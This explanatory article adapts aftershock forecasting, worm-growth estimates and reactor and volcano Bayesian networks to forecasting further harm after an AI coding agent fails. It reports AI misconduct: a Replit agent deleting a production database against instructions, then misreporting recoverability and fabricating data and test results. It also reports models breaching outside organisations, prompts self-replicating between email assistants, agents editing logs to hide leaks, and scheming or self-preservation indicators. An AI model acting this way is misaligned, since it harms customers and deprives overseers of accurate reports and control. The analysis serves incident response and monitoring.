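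As aftershocks arrive, USGS updates the weights on the values of a. It usually keeps b, c and p at their generic values, because fitting more than one parameter to a single sequence can give unstable results. It could instead fit a using only the current sequence. That usually gives a narrower forecast, which may be too narrow because it ignores how much past sequences have varied. Updating the weights keeps the forecast close to the generic one early on and moves it away only when the observations differ enough from the generic forecast.

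In the USGS (2021) schedule, the first automatic forecast comes out 20 minutes after the mainshock. Forecasts use only generic values until two hours after the earthquake, and the first forecast to include data from the sequence starts at four hours. Updates then become less frequent until a final forecast after a year. At 06:00, the invented duty team could likewise have a generic forecast ready within minutes, but only if someone had already worked out the generic values.

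Speed matters because, according to *A Prospect of Earthquake Prediction Research* (2013), the strongest aftershock in most sequences occurs within 24 hours. The data are also poorest then, because overlapping seismograms hide many of the smaller aftershocks. The paper proposes forecasting within that first day anyway and modeling the chance that instruments miss an earthquake of a given size.

The older USGS model assumes that the mainshock triggers every aftershock, so it may do badly when a large aftershock sets off many of its own. In the Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence (ETAS) model, which is self-exciting, every earthquake can trigger others, and larger ones trigger more. *Predictability in the ETAS Model of Interacting Triggered Seismicity* simulates the aftermath of a magnitude-7 earthquake. In that simulation, a forecast badly underestimates activity from about half an hour onwards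 if it leaves out aftershocks triggered by later aftershocks that have not yet been observed.

ETAS forecasts need realistic ranges as well as accurate averages. *High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California* (2009) compares daily ETAS forecasts with what happened in four triggered sequences. The observed counts varied too widely to fit within a 95% Poisson range around the average forecast, as the large standard deviations in the table above would suggest. Forecasters can get a more realistic range by simulating the sequence many times. *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (2026) describes how to do this with the ETAS model it uses as a benchmark. Each earthquake, observed or simulated, is assigned a random number of direct aftershocks at random times, and those are assigned their own. The simulation is run 100 times, and the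 spread of the results is the forecast. An operator with values for R and the half-life could simulate data losses the same way on a laptop.

### Whether the aftershock forecasts were right

The best public test followed a magnitude 6.4 earthquake in south-western Puerto Rico on 7 January 2020. USGS published ETAS-based forecasts and archived them, so nobody could adjust them afterwards. On 12 January, USGS's *Update for Puerto Rico* (2020) gave an 11% chance of an aftershock of magnitude 6.0 or larger within seven days. Checking whether such probabilities are accurate takes a long series of forecasts, because a single outcome can't show whether 11% was right.

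Close to 95% of the observed aftershock counts fell within the USGS forecasts' 95% ranges, according to *A Three-Year Update on the Performance of the USGS Aftershock Forecasts* (van der Elst, Hardebeck and Michael, 2023). The forecast probabilities of at least one aftershock also passed their tests. *Prospective and retrospective evaluation of the U.S. Geological Survey public aftershock forecast* (van der Elst, Hardebeck and colleagues, 2022), the peer-reviewed evaluation of the first year, also found that the forecasts performed well overall. ETAS performed substantially better than the older model in a retrospective comparison.

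These results are good, but they cover only one sequence, in a field with a long record of past sequences to learn from. *User-Centered Evaluation of the Performance of U.S. Geological Survey Aftershock Forecasts* (Schneider, Barall and colleagues, 2025) reports that USGS has evaluated its forecasts only for key sequences. In the paper's preliminary tests on simulated aftershocks of magnitude 6, 7 and 8 earthquakes, updating on the current sequence made forecasts more accurate and their ranges narrower, but also made them underpredict more. An AI operator that narrows its range after a few hours of data could have the same problem, and underpredicting would probably harm its customers more than overpredicting.

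Large aftershocks also became rarer relative to small ones as the Puerto Rico sequence went on, and the model captured this only in part. *A Prospective Evaluation of a Publicly Released ETAS Aftershock Forecast* (van der Elst, Michael and Hardebeck, 2021) suggests that the apparent change in the model's parameters may be partly linked to changes that seismologists made to the monitoring network and earthquake catalogue in response to the earthquake. Similarly, an AI company that turns on extra logging at 06:00 would start finding more losses, and a self-exciting model could show a rising R when only detection had improved.

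Seismologists can forecast aftershocks without a full physical theory. The review *Aftershock forecasting* (Hardebeck, Llenos and colleagues, 2024) concludes that physics-based forecasts sometimes match statistical ones but do not yet outperform them. This is encouraging for AI, where a company may not understand why its agent failed. But the statistical forecasts rely on catalogues of past aftershock sequences, and AI forecasters have no equivalent.

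### Estimating the early growth of a worm

Internet worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, are a closer precedent in that they spread through software. Early in an outbreak, almost every vulnerable computer is still uninfected, so each infected machine infects others at a roughly constant rate and the total grows exponentially. A defender can estimate that growth from the number of infected machines that monitors detect.

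Monitors that detect only some of a worm's infections can still show how fast it is spreading. If they detect 10, 20 and 40 infected machines at ten-minute intervals, the number of infections is doubling every ten minutes. If they detect only 1% of infections, the true numbers are 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000, but the doubling time is the same. The estimate fails if the detected share changes, for instance because news of the worm makes more people check their machines.

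Responders can also use the growth rate to set a target. With a doubling time of ten minutes and no clean-up so far, each infected machine infects another about every 14 minutes. To bring R below 1, responders would have to clean or disconnect machines within 14 minutes of infection, on average. If they can't, they need to slow the spread, perhaps by blocking the connection the worm uses.

Early growth is much less informative about how many computers the worm will eventually infect. If infections kept doubling, 4,000 would become 256,000 within an hour, but the worm can't infect that many if only 100,000 computers are vulnerable. Growth to 4,000 would look almost the same with 100,000 vulnerable computers as with a million. The coding agent's operator could estimate the upper limit more easily because it has a customer list. But a worm's growth is fairly regular because it runs the same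 copying code on every machine. Faulty code from an AI agent may do nothing in one customer's system and wipe another's, so early growth in the harm could be a poorer guide to later growth.

### Do errors by AI agents trigger more errors?

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite repeated instructions restricting changes, then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. It had earlier fabricated data and test results. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as a reason to treat earlier errors as warnings, and tests whether an agent's recent errors help predict its next ones.

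Their main dataset, AgentLogs, records coding agents at work on the code-sharing platform GitHub. They counted invalid actions and false claims about the project. In one session, an agent tried to read a script at the wrong path about five minutes in, and three minutes later wrongly reported that a piece of setup was missing. They fitted a self-exciting model and a comparison model that ignored earlier incidents to 85 sessions, and tested both on 78 other sessions containing 52 incidents. The comparison model was a fair one because it let the error rate vary with the repository, the type of AI model and the age of the session.

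The history model predicted the timing of errors better. Its log likelihood (the logarithm of the probability a model gives to what happened) was 10.0 units higher, with a 90% interval of 3.0 to 17.6. This is equivalent to a likelihood about 21% higher for each of the 52 incidents.

The second dataset, ODCV-Bench, contains 950 test runs in which agents carried out multi-step tasks with conflicting goals. It doesn't record the time of each step, so Yan and colleagues predicted whether each of 9,017 decisions would fail. The 270 failures were technical errors, such as a missing argument or a call to a tool that doesn't exist. Incident history again improved the held-out predictions, by 4.2 units per 1,000 decisions (90% interval 1.9 to 7.0), or about 15% per failure.

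Both analyses are described as exploratory. The AgentLogs sessions are a selected set that excludes any session with an unresolved action or claim. The labels are provisional, and some rest on evidence that would not have been available at the time of the error. The larger test set was chosen after the data had been explored. On an earlier split with only 26 test sessions, the 95% interval for the timing gain ran from −2.1 to 6.5, which includes zero. Even in the larger test set, only eight sessions contained more than one incident, so there are few examples of one error following another.

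Estimating R from these results is also difficult because errors can cluster when one causes the next or when a hard task produces several independently. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that hidden task difficulty, changes in activity and missing records can all create clusters. Past errors would help predict later ones in all these cases. But the cause matters when choosing a response, because correcting the first error prevents the second only if the first would have caused it.

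Some experiments do suggest that one error can trigger others. According to Yan and colleagues, Sinha and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into the earlier steps of a task and found that models then did worse on later steps. The effect persisted across model sizes but did not appear in the tested versions that reason at length before answering. If such reasoning models lack the effect more generally, an R measured on one generation of models could be too high for the next.

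The AgentLogs model also covers a much shorter period than a duty team needs. Its fixed memory terms fade over 0.8 to 3.2 minutes (a half-life of about two minutes at most), and it starts afresh in each session, so it can't show whether one customer's loss makes another's more likely six hours later. Most of the errors it counts would do no harm by themselves. At best, the results justify watching an individual agent more closely for a few minutes after a mistake.

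### Intrusion alerts and a model that did not scale

A much larger dataset gave a less favourable result. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (Gurjar and Camp, 2026) studied 251 million alerts about suspicious network traffic from a US public university's intrusion-detection system, collected from 120 sensors between December 2024 and February 2025. On a random 1% of the data, a self-exciting model fitted better than either a constant rate or a smoothly changing one. On the full data, the estimated triggering was substantially weaker, and the alerts looked more like the result of a rate that rises and falls gradually. Triggering was strongest when alerts were grouped into intervals of one or two minutes, and it weakened rapidly in longer intervals. The model also failed to generalise across severity levels.

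The better fit on the 1% sample is odd, because random sampling should hide triggering by usually dropping either the alert that caused another or the one it caused. The fit may therefore have reflected something else, such as busy and quiet periods. Alerts are also a poor measure of harm, since one automated scan can set off thousands of them.

Gurjar and Camp abandoned the self-exciting model and instead trained a machine-learning classifier to predict whether alerts would reach an extreme level (the top 5%) within 30 minutes. The classifier used the current alert rate, its recent change and its volatility. On later data, it identified between 69% and 98.5% of the minutes that preceded extreme levels, depending on the severity class. Some of those minutes were easy to identify because a surge was already under way. Still, a simple forecast from the current rate may serve a duty team better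 than a self-exciting model whose R nobody can estimate reliably. However, the classifier was trained on weeks of alerts, and a company facing a new fault would have only hours of data.

The two studies are broadly consistent. Yan and colleagues found that history helps over a few minutes within a single session, and Gurjar and Camp found signs of triggering at about the same timescale. Neither study found such an effect over the hours that matter for forecasting follow-on harm, and the AgentLogs model could not have detected one at that timescale.

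### Which AI harms could spread

Harm is most likely to spread where one system's output becomes another's input. Yan and colleagues cite an experiment by Cohen and colleagues (2025) in which malicious prompts copied themselves between AI email assistants, and each compromised assistant compromised others. This attack resembles a computer worm, and R would be a natural measure of its spread. Yan and colleagues also cite Xie and colleagues (2026), who tested six systems of cooperating agents and found that a single inserted error could lead to widespread failure and a persistent false consensus.

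Errors don't always grow as they spread. In other multi-agent systems, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) found that fabricated claims faded as they passed from agent to agent, though accurate information disappeared too. That would be consistent with an R below 1, but a forecaster can't assume the same of a different arrangement of agents. Harm from the faulty library in the invented case could grow or fade, depending on how many customers install the library and whether they test it first.

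People can also spread harm by copying misuse they have seen online, so each public example can lead to others. The surge in requests to Grok after Musk posted his own picture may have come partly from such copying. R for this kind of spread would depend on publicity and on whether the system still complied, and an engineer could find neither in the agent's logs.

Other harms seem to spread but actually share a cause. Research cited by Pan and colleagues has found that agents built on the same model tend to fail together. If 50 customers lose data in the same hour because they all received the same update, one loss need not have caused another. A self-exciting model fitted to this burst could give a high R and predict a chain reaction that never happens. Responders who relied on it would also focus on isolating the affected customers, even though the remaining 9,950 have the same fault.

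A controlled experiment can separate the two. Pan and colleagues describe a simulator test of self-driving software in which researchers injected errors into the modules that detect objects and locate the car. A model that let an error in one module raise the error rate in another fitted the data better than models that treated the modules as independent. The researchers knew which errors they had injected, but responders to a real incident would not have that information. Pan and colleagues find no field record that could be used to estimate these triggering rates for deployed AI agents. An operator could run a similar test before an incident by planting a harmless fault in one agent and counting how many others pick it up.

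Even a good estimate of R would not predict when further harm will occur. An earthquake's magnitude helps to predict how many aftershocks will follow, and aftershocks become less frequent in a known general pattern. AI incidents have no known equivalent of the magnitude or the pattern. The number of customers who lose data in the first hour might work as a magnitude, but nobody has tested this.

The way the rate of further harm declines affects the forecast for later days. If the chance for the first day is again 37% but the rate falls as in the aftershock formula, with p at 1 and c at 0.05 days (both chosen for illustration), the chance for the second day after a quiet first day is about 10%, compared with 3% under the six-hour half-life. After nine quiet days, the chance for the tenth is 1.6%, compared with practically zero under the half-life. In Puerto Rico, aftershocks were still occurring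 monthly three years after the mainshock.

There is also little reason to expect AI harm to follow either curve. Aftershocks fade whatever people do, but harm from a faulty library may continue at the same rate until somebody withdraws it, then stop almost at once. Yan and colleagues show in a simulation that the response can hide stronger triggering. They tripled the strength of triggering and let a learned policy decide when a human should take over. In runs that started under AI control, the policy raised the human's share of the time in control from 1% to 74%, and the average number of incidents fell slightly, from 5.6 to 5.1. Judged by incident counts alone, the system with stronger triggering would have looked safer.

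Some harm may also happen at a scheduled time. If an agent caused a loss at 05:00 and also scheduled a clean-up script for midnight, a self-exciting model with a six-hour half-life would estimate that the added risk had fallen to about a ninth of its starting level by the time the script ran.

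## Inferring what responders cannot see

An engineer can search for a scheduled clean-up script like the one in the last example. If the search turns up nothing, the team still has to judge how likely it is that a script exists and the search missed it. The script's existence is a hidden state, a fact about the system that responders must infer. After the coding agent's failure, the hidden states that matter most are probably these:

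- whether every copy of the agent has stopped
- whether passwords or other credentials that it left elsewhere still work
- whether it copied out code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model)
- whether another system has the same fault

Event trees and Bayesian networks turn partial evidence about such questions into probabilities. Both require someone to supply numbers beforehand, and most of those numbers don't exist yet for AI systems. The probabilities for the coding agent below are invented.

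### Following the branches of an event tree

An event tree starts from one event and branches at each later step that may or may not happen. The probability on each branch assumes that the earlier steps on its path have happened, so multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching its end.

Suppose the duty team wants to know the chance that an outsider uses a leaked credential to destroy a customer's data by 06:00 tomorrow. It puts the chance that the agent had an open route to the internet at 20%. If it had one, the chance that usable credentials remain outside is 50%. If they do, the chance that somebody uses them destructively within the window is 20%. The path has a probability of

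0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2%

and the first two steps alone give a 10% chance that usable credentials remain outside.

Evidence about an early step is easy to use. If an engineer confirms that the route was open, the first probability becomes 1 and the overall probability rises to 10%. But evidence is often about a later step. A search for leaked credentials concerns the second step, and its result should also change the team's estimate for the first. Updating that estimate requires reasoning backwards with Bayes' theorem.

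### A log search that finds nothing

If the starting probability is 10%, usable credentials remain outside in 100 of every 1,000 incidents like this one. A log search that detects them 70% of the time finds them in 70 of those incidents and misses them in 30. In the other 900 there is nothing to find. The search therefore comes back empty in 930 incidents, and credentials remain outside in 30 of those, or about 3%.

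If the search would detect them only 30% of the time, it misses 70 and comes back empty in 970. The probability then falls only to about 7%. In general, with a starting probability p and a detection rate d,

P(credentials outside, given an empty search) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Responders would probably report that both searches found no evidence of leaked credentials, although the weaker search leaves more than twice as much risk as the stronger one. A team that thinks the two detection rates are equally likely should use their average, 50%, which gives a 5% risk.

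Searching again helps only if the second search can find what the first one missed. A second, independent search, also with a 70% detection rate, would lower the probability from 3% to 1%. If the second search uses the same logs as the first, and the agent used a channel that those logs don't cover, the probability stays at 3%.

These figures also assume no false alarms. If the better search gave a false alarm in 5% of the incidents where no credentials had leaked, a positive result would mean a 61% chance of a leak, so someone would still have to check the finding.

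The other hidden states work the same way. The table assumes that responders would always see the reassuring observation if the bad state were absent.

| Hidden state | Starting probability | Observation | Chance of that observation if the state is present | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the agent is still running | 5% | No commands in the logs for an hour | 40% | 2% |
| The agent copied out code | 6% | No large uploads on record | 80% | 5% |
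| The agent copied out model weights | 1% | No large uploads on record | 5% | 0.05% |
| Another product has the same fault | 50% | No losses in 1,000 deployment-hours | 95% | 49% |

The upload record is good evidence about weights, because a large model's weights fill enormous files, but poor evidence about code, which may be small enough to email. The last row changes least because a fault that occurs once per 20,000 deployment-hours would usually not occur in 1,000 hours anyway.

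### Tracing an observation through a small network

A Bayesian network connects such questions. Each node is a fact about the system, and an arrow from one node to another means that the probabilities of the second depend on the first.

The network for this example has four nodes. The top node is whether the agent had an open route to the internet, which has a probability of 20%. Arrows run from it to whether usable credentials remain outside (50% if there was an open route) and whether the agent copied out the company's code (30% if there was). Both probabilities are zero without an open route. A last arrow runs from the credentials node to the result of the log search, which has a 70% detection rate.

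At 07:00 the search finds nothing. The probability of leaked credentials falls from 10% to 3%, as before, but responders can also follow the arrow back from leaked credentials to update the probability of an open route. Of the 930 imagined incidents in which the search finds nothing, 130 had an open route, so that probability falls from 20% to 14%. The other arrow leads from the route to copied code. The agent copied code in 30% of those 130 incidents, or 39, so the probability of copied code falls from 6% to 4%, even though nobody has looked for it yet.

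At 08:00 somebody finds the company's code on a public website, and the investigators establish that the agent put it there. The route must therefore have been open, which leaves only the 130 incidents in which it was. Credentials remain outside in 30 of those, so the probability that they are still outside in this incident rises from 3% to 23%, without any new evidence about the credentials themselves. A team that had closed that question at 07:00 should reopen it.

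The network assumes that once responders know the route was open, finding that code was copied doesn't change the probability that credentials were copied too. That is doubtful, because an agent that copies one kind of file may well copy others. If so, 23% is too low. Another arrow in the network could represent this link, but it would need its own probabilities.

Responders can use this result directly in the forecast. If there is a 20% chance that somebody uses the credentials destructively, the risk from this route rises from 0.6% to 4.6%. At 95% rollback coverage, there was already a 30% chance that copies still running the update would cause a further loss. If the two routes are independent, the combined chance is now 33%. The credentials add little to the total risk while hundreds of faulty copies are still running, but they could account for most of the remaining risk once the rollback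 is complete.

### Effects that outlast the agent's run

Responders need separate nodes for the agent and for what it leaves behind. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reports that a malicious software package from one of the models, apparently the package mentioned in the first section, had run on 15 systems.

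Further harm was still possible after the model had stopped, because 15 systems had the package. Even if responders were 95% sure of each clean-up, there would be a 54% chance that at least one of the 15 still had it, assuming any mistakes were independent. There could also be affected systems that nobody has counted.

### RASTEP, a network for reactor accidents

Nuclear emergency planners have a similar problem, because they must decide whether to evacuate a town without being able to look inside the damaged reactor. RASTEP is a Bayesian network that estimates the "source term", meaning what radioactive material a damaged plant will release, how much and when. Lloyd's Register, a British engineering and inspection company, developed it with the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority. The project had already run for more than ten years when Di Dedda, Olsson and colleagues described it in *RASTEP*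 (2018).

The developers set up almost everything before an accident. They draw a network for each type of plant, covering what started the accident, core cooling, heat removal, the fuel, the reactor vessel, the containment building and the release. Some of the network's probability tables follow from logic alone. For example, a plant with neither grid power nor working diesel generators has no AC power. Others come from the plant's existing safety studies or from expert judgement. In the 2018 version, the tables left out the uncertainty in those safety studies. The developers also simulate accidents and store the resulting releases in a library.

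During an accident, the user answers questions about things people can observe, such as whether the plant still has outside power. The user can leave a question blank. The network then updates the probabilities of the hidden nodes, such as whether the containment has ruptured, and ranks the stored releases by probability. *Nuclear and radiological emergency management and preparedness* (Rocchi, 2020) puts the number of questions in the tens, which a duty team could manage.

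RASTEP's current developers ran the most detailed test, reported in *Evaluation of the source term prediction capability of RASTEP* (Canepa, Riber Marklund and colleagues, 2022). They fed RASTEP plant readings step by step from three accidents simulated by another program, and randomly deleted some of the most influential readings to imitate broken sensors. In all three cases, RASTEP ranked the correct type of release first or second before the release began. In one case, where a pipe broke outside the containment, RASTEP identified the unfiltered release 58 minutes before it began.

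The longer lead times are less convincing. Canepa and colleagues say RASTEP predicted, 3.5 days ahead, that the molten core would burn through the concrete base in two of the accidents. But neither simulation reached that point. Canepa and colleagues assumed the burn-through would happen, partly because the network gives that outcome a higher probability than earlier and milder ones, so they did not check the prediction against an independent result. For the third accident, a total loss of power, they give the lead time as two days in one place and 3.5 in another. Three replays are also too few to check RASTEP's probabilities.

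The more recent *Current Status of RASTEP* (Galushin, Kumar and Olsson, 2026) reports that the model converges on the correct accident as users add observations, but is sensitive to certain key ones. A diagnostic tool should behave this way, but a mistaken answer to an influential question could badly distort the diagnosis early on. The validation in the paper still consists of comparisons with simulations.

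Other organisations have used RASTEP in two exercises under FASTNET, a European project on nuclear emergency tools. In the first, participants had a month to estimate releases for four accidents. The second ran in real time, and Rocchi calls it extremely useful but very challenging because of the time limits. He gives no accuracy scores for either exercise. RASTEP can only select a release that is already in its library, and Rocchi considers the project's library of about 120 accident sequences far from complete.

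Fast-running tools for estimating releases from nuclear accidents can disagree widely when information is limited. *Benchmarking of fast-running software tools used to model releases during nuclear accidents* (Devitt and Viktorov, 2015) describes a comparison of 17 tools using five hypothetical accidents. Some estimates of the release differed by orders of magnitude. Most of the tools needed more inputs than the organisers had supplied, so users filled the gaps with assumptions. Given the same early data, some users assumed that the containment would fail and others that it would hold.

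A Bayesian network can keep both possibilities open and assign each a probability, which helps when many facts are missing. But the comparison doesn't show that RASTEP would have been more accurate. The Swedish reactor case could not test RASTEP's accuracy because RASTEP supplied the reference answer.

### BET_EF, an event tree for volcanoes

Volcanologists have an event tree for a similar purpose. *BET_EF* (Marzocchi, Sandri and Selva, 2008) presents it, with free software, as a tool for long-term planning and emergencies. The first three branches are whether the volcano is in unrest, whether magma is causing the unrest, and whether an eruption will follow. Multiplying their probabilities gives the chance of an eruption in the forecast window.

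Before a crisis, the forecasters choose starting probabilities and the measurements to use, such as earthquake counts or ground uplift. They give each measurement two thresholds and a weight. A reading below the lower threshold counts as normal, one above the upper threshold as anomalous, and one in between as partly anomalous. During a crisis, they only need to enter the latest readings. A version for Campi Flegrei, a volcano near Naples, switches automatically between a background forecast and one based on the anomalies, as the diagram in *Operational eruption forecasting at high-risk volcanoes* shows.

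BET_EF also tracks the uncertainty in each branch's probability. It does this with a beta distribution, just as the gamma distribution represents uncertainty about a rate. A forecaster can arrive at 10% by reasoning as if they had seen one yes in ten cases, or ten in a hundred. One more yes would raise the first estimate to 18% but the second only to 11%. An AI company with no history of leaked credentials should reason as if it had seen only a few cases, so that its estimate moves quickly when evidence comes in.

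Marzocchi, Sandri and colleagues (2007), in *Real time eruption forecasting during a volcanic crisis*, tested the method in MESIMEX, an emergency exercise at Vesuvius. They set its parameters using physical models, the past behaviour of Vesuvius and similar volcanoes, and routine measurements from the site. Such an exercise can show whether a team can produce forecasts in time, but not whether the probabilities are right, because the organisers decide what the simulated volcano does.

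Volcanologists have also run the model on real measurements of Mount Etna's activity from January to July 2001, but whoever sets the thresholds after an eruption may know which signals came before it. Neither exercise is a track record like the one for aftershock forecasts in Puerto Rico.

### What an AI version would need

Both systems depend on instruments whose readings have a known relation to the hidden state. Sensors in a reactor can break, but the reactor can't edit their readings, whereas an AI agent may be able to edit the logs that responders search. Suppose that in half of the incidents where the agent leaves credentials outside, it also deletes the relevant entries. The detection rate then falls from 70% to 35%, and an empty search lowers the probability only to 7% instead of 3%. The company therefore needs at least some records that the agent cannot alter, such as network logs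 on a separate system.

Nuclear engineers can use known physics to simulate an accident that has never happened at a plant and work out which readings it would produce. An AI company would find this harder to replace. It could stage accidents by running its agent in an isolated copy of its service with a planted fault and recording the resulting logs. This would supply some of the missing probabilities, but only for faults that somebody thought to plant, and no physical law ensures that the agent would behave the same way in a customer's system.

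The network would also go out of date faster. A reactor keeps roughly the same design for decades, which makes ten years of development worthwhile, but a company may change the model behind its agent several times a year. Using the wrong model of a system can lead to errors. In the comparison that Devitt and Viktorov describe, a German team unfamiliar with Canadian reactors analysed one using a boiling-water design, and later discussions indicated that a pressurised-water design would have been more appropriate. An AI company could limit this problem by keeping the slower-changing parts of the network, such as which credentials open which systems, separate from the probabilities that describe the agent's behaviour.

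Software has one large advantage here. A company can revoke every credential the agent could have read and then test that the old ones fail, whereas responders can't repair a melting reactor core remotely. If the old credentials fail the test, it is almost certain that they no longer work. But somebody may already have used one to create a new account, and that possibility needs its own node and its own search.

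### Warning signs and their detection rates

The nearest thing to a list of instruments for loss of control comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for attacks. They distinguish indicators, which are behaviours to watch for, from indications, which are documented cases of those behaviours. They propose seven indicators:

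- scheming, or covertly pursuing goals other than the intended ones
- manipulation of people or other AI systems
- deception
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that works in training and fails elsewhere
- drift in the model or its behaviour over time

For several of these, the definitions include signs that an operator could look for. Unexpected network connections and unusual permission requests may reveal unauthorised acquisition of resources, and missing or inconsistent reasoning records are supposed to indicate scheming. But the definitions give no measured detection rate or false-alarm rate for any of the seven, and a Bayesian network needs both.

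The false-alarm rate matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose an agent schemes in one of every 1,000 sessions, and its reasoning record has gaps in 60% of those sessions and 5% of ordinary ones. Out of 10,000 sessions, about 6 scheming sessions and 500 ordinary ones would have gaps. Finding a gap would therefore raise the probability of scheming from 0.1% to 1.2%, which may justify a closer look but not a shutdown.

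Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also define warning levels from 0 to 5, and these are hard to apply to a single incident. They treat the Replit agent's deletion of a production database as evidence of deception, self-preservation and scheming. The description of level 4 includes both three indicators in one case and measurable harm. But they also call the case isolated and quickly contained, which sounds more like level 2. The right level depends on whether an incident must meet all of a level's conditions or only one, which they don't specify.

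The order of events in that case is also uncertain. In their account, the agent invented more than 4,000 user records after the deletion to hide it. Yan and colleagues, whose account is described in the previous section, say it invented the records before the deletion. If they are right, the fake records are much weaker evidence that the agent was trying to hide what it had done, and a forecaster should be less worried that it has hidden something else.

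Detection rates are probably easiest to measure for unauthorised acquisition of resources, because an operator can create known cases. For scheming, an operator has no independent way to tell which sessions in a deployed product involved it. Models that researchers have trained to behave deceptively could serve as known cases for testing a detector, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that safety training sometimes taught such models to hide the behaviour better. A detection rate measured on these models may also not apply to a model that became deceptive on its own.

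For leaked credentials, the coding agent's company could start with a drill. It could plant 20 harmless fake credentials outside its systems, by the routes an agent might use, and ask the duty team to find them from the logs. If the team found 14, the best estimate of the detection rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. If a search after a real incident found nothing, the chance that usable credentials remain outside would then be between 1% and 6%. Even that range assumes that a real leak would be as easy to find as a planted one.

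## Setting starting values before an incident

A drill with planted credentials gives the company a detection rate. The company's forecast needs about ten more numbers, and nobody will have time to look for them at 06:00. The company also has no settled practice to copy. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling from developers, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on what that means.

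### What to prepare

The company first needs a list of scenarios. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) list scenarios for cyberattacks that use AI by combining types of attacker, target and attack, which gives 560 combinations in their example. They drop the implausible ones and keep a few that matter most given past attacks or AI's particular strengths. The coding agent's company could combine what failed (the model, a tool or a permission setting) with the four routes to further harm and where the agent runs (the company's servers or the customer's). That gives only 24 combinations, and many can share a risk model.

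Each scenario then needs a model that suits how the harm arises, such as a constant rate for a fault that is still running. Murray and colleagues find that smaller steps are easier to estimate, but warn that splitting a step leaves out pathways that an expert would have allowed for in one overall judgement. A three-step event tree that the duty team understands is probably more useful during an incident than one with thirty steps.

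The models also need a live record of how many copies are running, by version and location, and what each copy has permission to do. An agent with read-only access can't delete a database, so counting its hours as exposure makes the agents that can delete one look safer than they are.

The table below is an example configuration for the invented company. All its numbers are illustrative.

| Route to further harm | Model | Starting value | 90% range | Live data |
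|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty copies still running | Constant rate | One loss per 100,000 deployment-hours | One per 25 million to one per 26,000 | Copies by version, commands run |
| Faulty code in a shared library | Self-exciting | R of 0.5; half-life of 6 hours | 0.2 to 1.25; 1.5 to 24 hours | Installations of the library |
| Leaked credentials | Event tree | Open route 20%; credentials outside 50%; destructive use 20% | 1% to 53%; 5% to 95%; 1% to 53% | Permissions, separate network logs |
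| Damage from the rollback | Constant rate | One loss per 500,000 copies rolled back | One per 10 million to one per 170,000 | Rollback progress |
| Anything not listed | Fixed allowance | 5% in the first 24 hours | 0.2% to 13% | None |

A full version would add rows for things like scheduled scripts. It would also state the forecast question and the responses to compare, such as the approval step, the rollback and a complete shutdown.

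The last part of the configuration names the people who may change it. The duty engineer could enter the counts and decide which rows apply. Only an on-call analyst could change a starting value, and they would record the time and reason. Neither should be the manager who decides whether the service stays up, because that manager may want a low forecast.

### Where the numbers can come from

The company's own record of earlier faulty updates is the best source for the first row, because it already uses the right unit. Suppose the loss rates of those updates averaged one per 100,000 deployment-hours, with a standard deviation 1.4 times the average. A gamma distribution with the same average and spread has

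shape = (average / standard deviation)² = 0.5

exposure = shape / average = 50,000 deployment-hours

which is the starting value used for the running fault in the earlier calculations. The record has to include faulty updates that did no damage, or the average will be too high. A new company won't have such a record at all.

Data from similar technologies can fill some gaps. Ordinary software is a reasonable guide to the damage a rollback might cause, because replacing one version with another works much the same way whether or not the program contains an AI model. It tells forecasters little about how often an agent will decide to delete something. A starting value borrowed from another company's agent needs a wide uncertainty range, as do aftershock values borrowed from other regions.

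Tests of what an agent can do set upper limits on some of the probabilities. If testers ask the agent to send a credential out of an isolated copy of the service and it fails in all 50 independent attempts, its chance of success under those conditions is below 6%, at 95% confidence. A success would be less informative, because an agent that can do this when asked may never do it unasked. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output.

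*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) ranks kinds of evidence for a related task, judging whether a type of AI harm is growing. It puts direct measurement first, then combinations of partial sources, then expert judgement, and it gives no estimate if the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. By that rule the company should have no starting value for its running fault, because the 90% range in the first row covers a factor of nearly 1,000. But the duty team has to act with or without an estimate, whereas someone studying a yearly trend loses little by not giving one. The bottom of the range also hardly matters, because any rate that low means almost no further losses.

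### Why incident counts are not rates

Public incident databases look like an obvious source of event rates. The trouble is that a database records the product of three quantities:

reported incidents = event rate × exposure × reporting fraction

If the count doubles, we can't tell from the count alone whether the systems have become twice as dangerous, people are using them twice as much, or journalists are covering twice as many of the failures.

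Self-driving cars allow a rare check on incident counts drawn from media reports, because California requires companies testing the cars to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports, from January 2019 to February 2025. The highest monthly count was 4 in the database and 22 in the state's reports. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, and at most 0.20 after allowing for late reporting.

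They also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as rapid expansion or a stable, controlled level, borrowed from public-health descriptions of epidemics. The phase was the same in both sources for 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Some of the mismatch may come from differences in coverage, because the media series seems to have included Tesla cars under human supervision and a few incidents outside California. Even so, the news would have been a very poor basis for estimating the real collision rate.

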